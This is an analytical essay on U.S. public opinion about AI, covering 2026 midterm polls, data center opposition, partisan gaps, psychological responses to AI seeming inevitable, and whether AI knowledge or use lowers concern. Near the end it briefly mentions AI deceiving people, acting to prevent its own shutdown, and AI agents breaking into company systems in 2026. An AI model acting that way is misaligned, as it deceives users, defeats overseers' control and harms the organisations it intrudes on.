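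The experiments also test only part of what the critics claim. Participants can rate every danger highly without having to choose among them. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so a warning about extinction could still push bias off the agenda of a Senate hearing while the public went on worrying about both. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the dangers, which is closer to how issues compete for attention, but their published test relies on the ratings. Participants also read five headlines only once, whereas Americans in 2026 read such warnings for months.

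As far as the polls show, events in 2026 were consistent with the experiments. After the September warnings, about eight in ten Americans still considered protecting workers a high priority, and Quinnipiac found little change in the share who expected AI to harm their daily lives.

Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich statement that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepted the finding but objected to the post Hoes had used to promote it, which called extinction risk "sci-fi doom". The reply fairly points out that any bias Hoes had would have favoured the distraction claim, which makes the result easier to believe.

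Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact. Human extinction would have a larger impact than biased hiring software, so many people were probably expressing their general feeling about AI on every scale, as respondents to the Future of Life Institute's list of risks seem to have done.

### How much AI counts when people vote

People can worry about AI without caring enough to base their vote on it. Gallup's question about the most important problem facing a country is one of the best measures of how much an issue matters to people. According to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026), about a third of Americans named politics and government between March and October 2025. Many younger people named the economy or the cost of living. AI isn't among the leading answers AP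 describes, so the share who named it was probably small, at least before 2026.

Pollsters who read out a list of issues before the November 3, 2026, midterm elections got much higher figures for AI. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults and a Gallup question about data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* gives Gallup's figures for other issues.

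| Survey, October 2026 | Answer counted | AI or data centers | Top issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Very important to their vote | AI: 44% | Economy: 84% |
| AP-NORC | Among the most important issues in their vote | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% |
| Gallup | Extremely important to their vote | Data center construction: 30% | Economy and healthcare: 50% each |

AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues on Pew's list, just below abortion and gun policy and just above the size of the federal government. Voters could call as many issues as they liked very important, and the 16 percentages add up to 823%, so the average voter chose about eight. Being one of those eight is weak evidence that an issue affects someone's vote.

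In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Cygnal's head, Brent Buchanan, reported the result, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many voters seem to want action on AI even though it doesn't decide their vote.

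The exit polls, which survey people who have just voted or are voting early, show a similar contrast. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue. This is consistent with Cygnal's 1%, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason.

The lack of a clear choice between the parties may also keep people who care a lot about AI from basing their vote on it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans more. Even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own side was better equipped to handle it.

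Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. That record exaggerates their strength nationally, because such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organized. But national polls also found more opposition than support, by a margin that depended on whether people could give a neutral answer.

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their local area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed and 21% in favour. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), only 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, which matches Gallup's figure.

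Most opposition to data centers does not come from fear of advanced AI. In TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 adults they questioned in August opposed a data center in their community. The opponents' most common reason was the environment, at 28%, followed by noise and other effects on their quality of life (15%), distrust of AI or its industry (13%) and higher utility bills (10%). Many of the people who voted against data centers would presumably vote against any large plant that used as much water and electricity.

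The issue may have helped the Democrats win control of Congress, but this is less certain than the article's headline suggests. Among opponents of data centers in the August survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting intention after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, but people who had already turned against Trump may have turned against data centers because he promoted them. The researchers claim only that Republican ties to the industry "may have contributed" to the party's defeat.

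NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power, the advocacy group that released the poll, has an interest in that result. CBS found that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a new one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. The Democrats' victory can be explained without AI, since the economy ranked far above it in every list of issues and Trump's approval was in the thirties. Data centers could have mattered in close races where candidates campaigned on them, as Sherrod Brown did in Ohio, but exit polls can't show how people would have voted otherwise.

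### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

In June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. By autumn 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried on most measures, but majorities of both parties still wanted tighter control of AI. The table shows how much the gap between the parties depends on the question.

| Survey | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
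|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Rutgers, July 2026 | AI needs strict regulation | 62% | 57% |
| Rutgers, July 2026 | Confident that AI acts in the public interest | 44% | 56% |
| TPM, August 2026 | Oppose a data center in their community | 76% | 52% |
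| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | AI is very important to their vote | 54% | 34% |

The partisan gap on regulation was 24 points in Annenberg's survey and 5 points in Rutgers'. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done under Trump. Rutgers asked a question that didn't involve him, which was whether AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks or lightly regulated to promote innovation. Trump had also opposed slowing AI down by the time AP-NORC asked about its pace. Part of the partisan gap on AI therefore probably reflects attitudes to Trump.

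The Rutgers survey contains the best evidence that people's views of AI follow politics, because it repeated the same question. In late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the figure for all adults stayed at 46%. If a change in what AI can do had caused the shift, both parties should have moved in the same direction. The likelier cause is the change of president, together with technology executives' closeness to Trump, though Rutgers didn't test this.

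Rutgers used an opt-in sample, so its exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the sample is unlikely to explain shifts of 11 and 12 points in opposite directions, because both surveys were large and a general bias in the panel would have affected both years.

Pew's 20-point gap on AI as a voting issue also overstates how far the parties differ on AI itself. Democrats rated 12 of the 16 issues as more important than Republicans did, perhaps because voters whose party is out of power have more complaints. The average gap across all the issues was about 13 points, so perhaps 7 points of the AI gap are specific to AI. The gap on climate policy was 51 points.

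Annenberg's researchers asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each of eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still very large, so the question mostly measures loyalty to a candidate. There is better evidence that AI is less partisan in the 22% of each party who expected the two to do about the same on AI, double the share who thought so about the economy.

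Republicans and Democrats disagree more about why AI needs attention than about whether it does. Similar shares of each party told AP-NORC that human control, workers' jobs and innovation should be high priorities. Republicans were more likely to also prioritize economic growth and competition with countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to also prioritize the environment. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI.

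Political scientists have warned that politicians could widen these differences. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers, and found four sets of beliefs about AI's effect on the economy. People who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers favoured policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists favoured retraining and education. These beliefs lined up with party preferences. Politicians could therefore win support by promising one side protection from AI or the other side growth, much as they already do with trade.

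## Whether believing AI is inevitable changes what people want

Politicians who promise to protect voters from AI need voters to believe that protection is possible. Most Americans expect companies to build advanced AI, and some think nobody could prevent it. Believing that it can't be prevented could make people more favorable to advanced AI or more opposed to it. It could also leave what they want unchanged but make them lose hope of acting on it. Most psychological research on how people respond to things they can't avoid has looked at elections, tuition fees and traffic laws.

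### Three possible responses

Anticipatory rationalization means coming to like an outcome, or mind it less, because one expects it to happen. An employee who learns that her office is moving out of town may start to see advantages in the move, such as easier parking. If people respond to AI this way, those who are convinced it is coming should see more good in it and be less keen to hold it back.

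Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that somebody is taking away. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Psychological Reactance*, trace the idea to a theory that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. In an early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues offered people a choice of records as a gift, and people rated one record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it. People who respond to AI this way should oppose it more strongly when told they have no say.

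Resignation means still wanting something but no longer trying to get it. The truck driver Ron Theusch, who thought he could do nothing about AI, is an example. Resignation can follow reactance. In 1975 Brehm and Camille Wortman proposed that people who expect to have control fight for it at first and give up after repeated failure.

The three responses would produce different survey results. The table shows the result to expect from each as people become more convinced that advanced AI is coming.

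| Response | Liking for advanced AI | Support for a pause or strict rules | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Reactance | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Resignation | No change | No change | Falls |

Most polls on AI measure only whether people like it or which policies they support, so they would miss resignation completely. Someone campaigning for a pause in AI development and someone who has given up hope of one can both tell a pollster that they favour it.

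### Experiments on likely and certain outcomes

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested rationalization in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. The researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person first read one of five election forecasts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, from a supposed group of experts who had predicted the last four elections almost exactly. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

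Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when forecasts made it look more likely, and a Bush presidency as less desirable when his chances looked poor. Democrats also rated a Gore presidency lower when he seemed likely to lose. They rated a Bush presidency higher when he seemed likely to win, but this effect could have been due to chance (P = 0.07). The forecasts didn't change the ratings of people who supported neither party.

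An election forecast also tells people what everyone else thinks, so partisans may have been following the crowd. To avoid this problem, Kay and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. Each student read about a very large increase, a small increase, a very large cut or a small cut. Students minded a very large increase less when it was more likely, and they valued a very large cut less when it was unlikely. The likelihood made no difference to how they saw small changes. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalize only what matters to them.

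The students still rated cuts as far more desirable than increases, so likelihood weakened their preferences without reversing them. If the same happens with AI, people who think it is inevitable would mind it somewhat less, but most of them could still want it stopped.

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that whether people rationalize a restriction or resist it depends on whether the restriction is certain. In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

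Students who thought the law was certain to take effect liked lower speed limits more than students who had read only the expert advice (P = 0.04). Those who thought it was only likely to take effect liked them less than the advice-only group did (P = 0.06). The two effects were almost equal in size, and both appeared among frequent drivers but not among students who rarely drove.

The second experiment, with 258 American adults, was about a ban on using a phone while driving. Some participants read that the ban was certain, and others that there was a "quite small" or a "reasonable" chance that officials would vote it down. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. People who read that an American ban was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. People who read that it might be voted down said that it mattered more, even when the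 chance of that was "quite small". A ban in India had neither effect, so the results are hard to explain by people assuming that a certain law is a better one.

If this held for AI, an executive who convinced people that nobody can stop superintelligence would make them more accepting of it, while one who called it 95% likely would make them more hostile. But the finding may not carry over, because speed limits and phone bans take away something people do, whereas a company that builds superintelligence doesn't forbid anything. Edelman measured the feeling that AI is being forced on people, which is closer to Laurin and colleagues' cases, but that feeling is about the AI already in people's phones and workplaces.

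The two papers also seem to conflict. Laurin and colleagues write that most research on rationalization had involved events that had happened or definitely would. Yet Kay's students looked more favorably on a tuition increase that was only 80% likely, and similar odds provoked resistance in the later experiments. One explanation is that a tuition increase doesn't remove a particular freedom. Another is that Kay and colleagues had no comparison group that read no forecast, so their students may have resented a possible increase at all three likelihoods, but least at 80%. Advanced AI is more like a tuition increase or an unwelcome president than a phone ban, so the 2002 experiments are probably the better guide.

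### When a change takes effect

Kristin Laurin later studied what happens when a change people expect becomes real. Laurin's 2018 paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization*, describes three field studies, one of them preregistered.

San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles in 2014. Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements, and the 50 who answered just after the ban began were more favourable to it than the 29 who answered just before, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The two groups were different people, so the gap could partly come from who happened to click on the advertisement.

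The next study followed smokers in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that smokers who answered a second survey after the law began estimated that they did a lower share of their smoking in the banned places than they had estimated the first time. Smokers who answered the second survey just before the law began didn't change their estimates. Laurin suggests that smokers were playing down how much the law affected them. They may also have been reluctant to admit to smoking in places where it was now illegal.

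In the preregistered study, Laurin surveyed the same Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to his presidency became more favourable once he took office, even among those who had preferred another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. This seemed to happen because the presidency felt more real to them. This is the strongest of the three studies because Laurin compared the same people's attitudes before and after the inauguration and had published the analysis plan in advance.

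Laurin concluded that polls taken before a policy begins overestimate the opposition it will meet. If the same is true of AI, some of the 64% of Americans who said in 2025 that they wanted superhuman AI held back would become more accepting once it existed. But advanced AI may not start on a known date, as laws and presidencies do. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, a third of Americans thought that artificial general intelligence already existed. People might therefore adjust at different times, or so gradually that no poll would detect the change.

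The same tendency could also help people who want to hold AI back. Two of Laurin's three cases were bans, and people became more accepting of both once they were in force. If Congress passed a pause on superhuman AI, some people who opposed the pause would probably grow more accepting of it.

The size of the effect also seems to depend on the issue. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court established them in 1973, while attitudes toward same-sex marriage changed less after the Court legalized it.

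### How well these findings have held up

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2002 or 2012 experiments, but a large replication of related work failed. Kay and colleagues drew partly on cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel uneasy when they notice a conflict between their beliefs and actions, and change one to fit the other. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a classic dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people and did not find the expected result. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), a commentary that Vaidis co-wrote, discusses how much to conclude from this. One failed method doesn't refute the whole theory, and the 2002 experiments concerned events that participants hadn't caused, which dissonance researchers rarely study.

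Kay and colleagues also drew on system justification, the theory that people are motivated to see their society as fair. *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, reports a failed replication in that research too. In 2026 Kakimoto and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in Japan and found none of the effects that Kay and other colleagues had reported in 2005.

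*Turning Restriction Into Change*, an article on an environmental scheme, comes closest to testing Laurin and colleagues' distinction. About 110 people read that the scheme was voluntary, mandatory in a relative sense or mandatory in an absolute sense. Neither mandatory version produced significantly more reactance than the voluntary one. The article's averages and regression results also conflict on which mandatory version produced more reactance, so it can't support either side.

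The original studies were small, with about 25 people per group in Laurin and colleagues' first experiment and about 17 per group in Kay and colleagues' tuition experiment. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect. A study comparing two groups of 25 has that chance only if the groups differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. A small study can still get a significant result when the true effect is modest, but usually only when chance has exaggerated it. Rationalization may therefore be real but weaker than these papers suggest.

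### Expecting AI and wanting it regulated

In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, 75% of American adults expected expert-level AI and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 48% must have held both views. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe.

This counts against the idea that people who think AI is coming stop wanting to restrain it. Support for a pause is better evidence than support for regulation, because a person who has accepted that AI is coming might well want it to come slowly and under strict rules, but has less reason to ask for development to stop.

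People can also expect something and still hate it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people how likely various AI developments were within ten years and how they felt about each, and put the answers on scales from −100% to 100%.

| In ten years, AI... | Expectation | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7% | −66.1% |
| supervises our private life | 55.6% | −50.6% |
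| knows everything about me | 43.8% | −47.0% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1% | −45.8% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | −43.4% |

Respondents expected criminal misuse more than any other item in the table, and they disliked it the most, even more than the destruction of humanity.

None of this rules out the milder kind of rationalization that Kay and colleagues found. Suppose that 75% of Americans would support a pause if they all thought AI was avoidable, but that believing it is inevitable has lowered the figure to 65%. A poll would show only the 65%, so to measure the effect, researchers would also need to know how many of the same people would support a pause if they thought AI was avoidable.

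Comparing people in the survey who expect advanced AI with those who don't wouldn't settle the question either, because the two groups differ in other ways, including how much they know about what AI can do. Bryson Gillette sorted adults into high, moderate and low knowledge groups (24%, 61% and 15% of the sample). In those groups, 86%, 74% and 59% expected expert-level AI, and 71%, 58% and 45% wanted it held back. If expecting AI had no effect on what people want, and the two beliefs were unrelated within each knowledge group, a rough calculation shows that about 60% of people who expect expert-level AI would still want it held back, compared with about 57% of everyone else. A researcher could easily mistake that gap for reactance.

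Age would also make people who expect expert-level AI look more likely to want it held back, because older people were more likely to do both. Among people aged 55 and over, 79% expected expert-level AI, compared with 72% of younger adults. Education would have the opposite effect, because graduates were more likely than others to expect expert-level AI (80% to 72%) and made up a larger share of its supporters than of the public.

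Trust in government, which Bullock and colleagues linked to support for restrictions, also matters. Someone who distrusts the government may doubt both that officials could stop AI and that they should have the power to try. That person would believe AI is inevitable and oppose a ban, which could look like rationalization even though distrust led to both views.

Wishes can also change expectations. Kay and colleagues cite a study of the 1980 election in which voters' preference for a candidate and their belief that he would win had an average correlation of 0.51. This could mean that voters warm to likely winners, or that they persuade themselves their favourite will win. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) separated wishes from prior beliefs in a preregistered experiment with 900 people before the 2016 election. People changed their forecasts more when new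 evidence favoured the candidate they wanted. Those who dread superhuman AI might likewise persuade themselves that something will prevent it. Their wishes and expectations would then match, as they would if people had rationalized an outcome they already expected.

Finally, expecting superhuman AI gives people an ordinary reason to want rules for it. Someone who thinks that nobody will ever build it has little reason to care about a pause. This would make people who expect it more supportive of a pause even if they didn't resent losing a freedom, and a survey couldn't easily distinguish this effect from reactance.

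The survey also asked people only whether they thought somebody would develop advanced AI, not how sure they were, though Bryson Gillette writes of the "perceived inevitability" of the technology. Someone who thought it 60% likely would have given the same answer as someone who thought it certain. That difference may matter, because Laurin and colleagues found that people responded in opposite ways to a likely restriction and a certain one.

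Polls show some signs of resignation. In Pew's June 2025 survey, so many adults felt they had little or no control over AI in their lives, and so many wanted more control, that at least 18% must have been in both groups. Resignation could also be one of several reasons so few of the Americans who want strict rules for AI vote on the issue.

### Experiments that come close

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only whether people read that AI is inevitable. The closest experiments vary other descriptions of AI.

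The FrameWorks Institute, an American organization that studies how to communicate about social issues, advises campaigners to distinguish AI from human thinking. Its *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) says this "reduces fatalism and fear" and leaves more room for holding people accountable. The advice draws on research into what the public assumes. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a common tendency to see AI as a force opposed to humankind, which makes it harder to notice the people who design and use it. Those who don't notice these people may also find it harder to imagine anyone deciding not to build AI.

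FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the experiments behind the advice. In three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, the institute recruited 7,867 American adults from an opt-in panel. It randomly assigned some to read a short message and others to read nothing, then asked everyone about AI and about policies to prevent it from causing harm. All the messages explained what AI is or how it can be biased. None addressed whether people could choose not to build it, so the experiments don't show that a belief in inevitability causes fatalism or that removing the belief would end it.

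There is also little research on determinism. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, lists an experiment called *Technology, the Latent Conqueror*, which used science-fiction films and writing about AI. Judging by its title, the experiment studied people's "perception and awareness" of technological determinism, not how believing in it affects the policies they want.

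Short texts can change what people want from AI policy. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, people who read about AI's environmental benefits became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). A text about inevitability could plausibly have a similar effect, though people may hold firmer opinions about superintelligence than about AI's effect on the environment.

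### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning half of their participants to read an argument that advanced AI is inevitable, and the other half an argument that it is a choice. Both texts would describe the same technology, benefits and dangers. One might argue that too many countries and companies are competing for anyone to stop, and the other that governments have restricted dangerous technologies before and could do so again. Random assignment would give the two groups about the same knowledge, age, education and trust.

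The participants would then answer three sets of questions, matching the three columns of predictions: how good or bad advanced AI would be, whether they support a pause or strict regulation, and whether they would do anything about it. Because people may say they would act and then not do so, a better test of action would offer participants a real petition or a form for contacting their representative and count how many used it.

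The researchers would also have to check that the texts had changed people's beliefs. When Kay and colleagues tested their tuition forecasts on a separate group of students, raising the stated chance from 20% to 80% increased the average rating of likelihood only from 4.26 to 6.00 on a nine-point scale. Three-quarters of Americans already expect expert-level AI, so the text on inevitability may change few beliefs, and most of any difference between the groups might come from the text that calls AI a choice. A third group that read neither text would show which of the two had an effect. A fourth could read that advanced AI is very likely but still avoidable, to test Laurin and colleagues' finding that people resist what they would otherwise accept when they have a small chance of escaping it.

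Neither text should mention what most people think, or participants may follow the majority. The researchers also cannot honestly present inevitability as a fact, because nobody knows whether it is true. They could instead use published arguments from people who hold each view, and explain the purpose of the study afterwards.

The experiment would need many participants. For a yes-or-no question, the number in each group is

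n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who say yes and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 is the same figure that pollsters use for 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives 80% power. With p at 50%, where the requirement is largest, and a difference of 5 percentage points, this is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group. Two groups would take about 3,140 people and four groups about 6,280. If support for a pause is nearer 65%, each group needs only about 1,430.

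With 1,570 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. If the true difference is 5 points, the observed one will fall below 3.5 by chance about one time in five. YouGov's 2023 experiment on the wording of a pause had about 333 people per group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 11 points or more.

Even 1,570 people per group may be too few if most people don't care much about AI. Kay and colleagues found rationalization only among people with a stake in the outcome, and Laurin and colleagues found the same for reactance. If a text shifts support by 5 points among the half of the public that cares and not at all among the rest, the average shift is 2.5 points, which would take about 6,280 people per group to detect. Researchers could use a much smaller sample if they asked people how much they care about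 AI before showing them the text, and then recruited mostly those who do.

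## Whether knowing or using AI lowers concern

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to want it held back. This goes against the common view in the AI industry that people fear AI because they don't understand it or haven't used it.

Most people make a similar assumption about demand for AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, ran four small polls in which 64% to 74% of people predicted that those who know more about AI want to use it more. They also asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose those who know more about AI.

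### AI experts and the public

Pew's comparison of experts with the public looks like good evidence for the industry's view. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 adults from Pew's panel in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States and confirmed that they worked on AI.

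| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
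| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI's effect on work and on themselves, but just as worried about false information and just as keen to have more control. Both groups worried more that government regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far.

Experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. They chose to work on AI, and many of them earn their living from it. Someone who decided as a student that AI does more harm than good probably left the field and never appeared on a list of conference speakers. Pew also had no reliable figures for the makeup of the whole field, so it couldn't weight the experts' answers, which represent only the people who replied.

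The experts also disagreed among themselves. Of the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. The women were closer to men in the general public (22%) than to their male colleagues. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. On one question the experts were much more pessimistic than the public, with 62% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of all adults.

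### People who use AI and people who don't

In March 2026 YouGov asked Americans about their experience with AI and its likely effect on society.

| Experience with AI | Share of adults | Expect negative effects | Expect positive effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22% | 26% | 39% |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 51% | 14% |
| Have only seen others use it | 17% | 62% | 4% |
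| Have neither used it nor seen it used | 14% | 60% | 2% |

People who had never used AI were the most negative about it, but trying AI seems to make less difference than using it often. Occasional users were 9 to 11 points less negative than non-users, while regular users were 25 points less negative than occasional users. Much of the larger gap could exist because people who try a chatbot and dislike it don't become regular users. Politics may also play a part, since 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones, and conservatives were more likely to expect good from it.

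Pew's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of people who never use chatbots gave a lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information and 45% distrust of the answers. Only 29% gave not knowing how to use them as a major reason. Many non-users therefore stay away because of what they already think of AI, and their opinion causes their lack of experience at least as much as the reverse.

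*Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, found that people at ease with technology saw less risk in generative AI, while people unfamiliar with it were more afraid. This is weak evidence that being at ease with technology lowers concern, because researchers can't randomly assign that trait.

### An experiment with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) avoids this problem with an experiment. In July 2023, YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age Britons who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers randomly assigned 504 of them to a group encouraged to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to use it, so people who already liked AI should have been about equally common in both groups.

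Both groups did the same three tasks. They improved a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two texts on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. Then they gave their views on AI.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
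| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| Products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
| My job is likely to be replaced by AI or other automation | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |

The first four differences are larger than chance would usually produce, but the last is not. The effect on the perceived threat to humanity has a 95% range of about 4 to 16 points, so it could be modest or large. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more negative, so their own expectations are unlikely to have produced the result.

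The experiment is the best evidence for the industry's claim, but about two-thirds of the participants were men and nearly four in five had a degree. Only about 16% of the people YouGov screened had an account, so nearly everyone who had avoided ChatGPT was left out. Haslberger and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, since complete beginners might have been more impressed. But beginners who had stayed away out of distrust might have reacted quite differently. Participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

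The tasks also showed people how a chatbot could help them. When participants wrote about AI and jobs in their own words, the ChatGPT group put slightly more emphasis on AI's current limitations. Some of them may have worried less because ChatGPT was less powerful than they had imagined. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) warns that its results date from mid-2023, and that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and companies adopt it widely. AI agents that break into companies' systems, as several did in 2026, would give a very different first impression from a chatbot that tidies up an email.

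Even so, a majority of the people who had just used ChatGPT (58.3%) still wanted the government to limit some forms of AI.

### Tested and claimed knowledge

Polls usually measure knowledge of AI by asking people how much they know. The Future of Life Institute's survey also tested respondents with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Bryson Gillette reports their views on superhuman AI by test score.

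| View of superhuman AI | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Loss of control is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Never build it, or only once it is shown to be safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Let development go on as now, or faster | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The 31-point gap on extinction is far larger than the margin of error, but it isn't all due to knowledge. Some low scorers probably clicked through the survey without reading, which would lower their ratings of everything. That alone would produce similar gaps for benefits and risks, but averaged over the lists, high scorers were about 25 points more likely than low scorers to call a risk of superhuman AI a good reason not to build it, and only 8 points more likely to call a benefit a good reason to build it.

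The test partly sorts people by whether they have heard alarming things about AI, because some of its questions are about AI's ability to deceive people and to act to prevent its own shutdown. Just under half answered the deception question correctly, and fewer the shutdown question, whereas most knew that AI can recommend films and translate text. High scorers were also older, with 47% aged 55 or over, and older people in this survey were more cautious about advanced AI.

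The result reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who called their knowledge advanced or expert, and 39% among technology workers, daily users of AI and people with low test scores. Of those who wanted superhuman AI held back, 55% claimed no knowledge or only a basic understanding, and 27% had never used AI tools. Someone who looked only at claimed knowledge would have concluded that caution comes from ignorance.

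Some self-described experts know a lot and have good reasons for their optimism. Others may overrate themselves, and a few may be careless respondents who pick the most positive answer each time. A careless respondent would claim to be an expert and to use AI every day, support unrestricted development and fail the test. Bryson Gillette doesn't publish the test scores of self-described experts, so the share of each kind is unknown.

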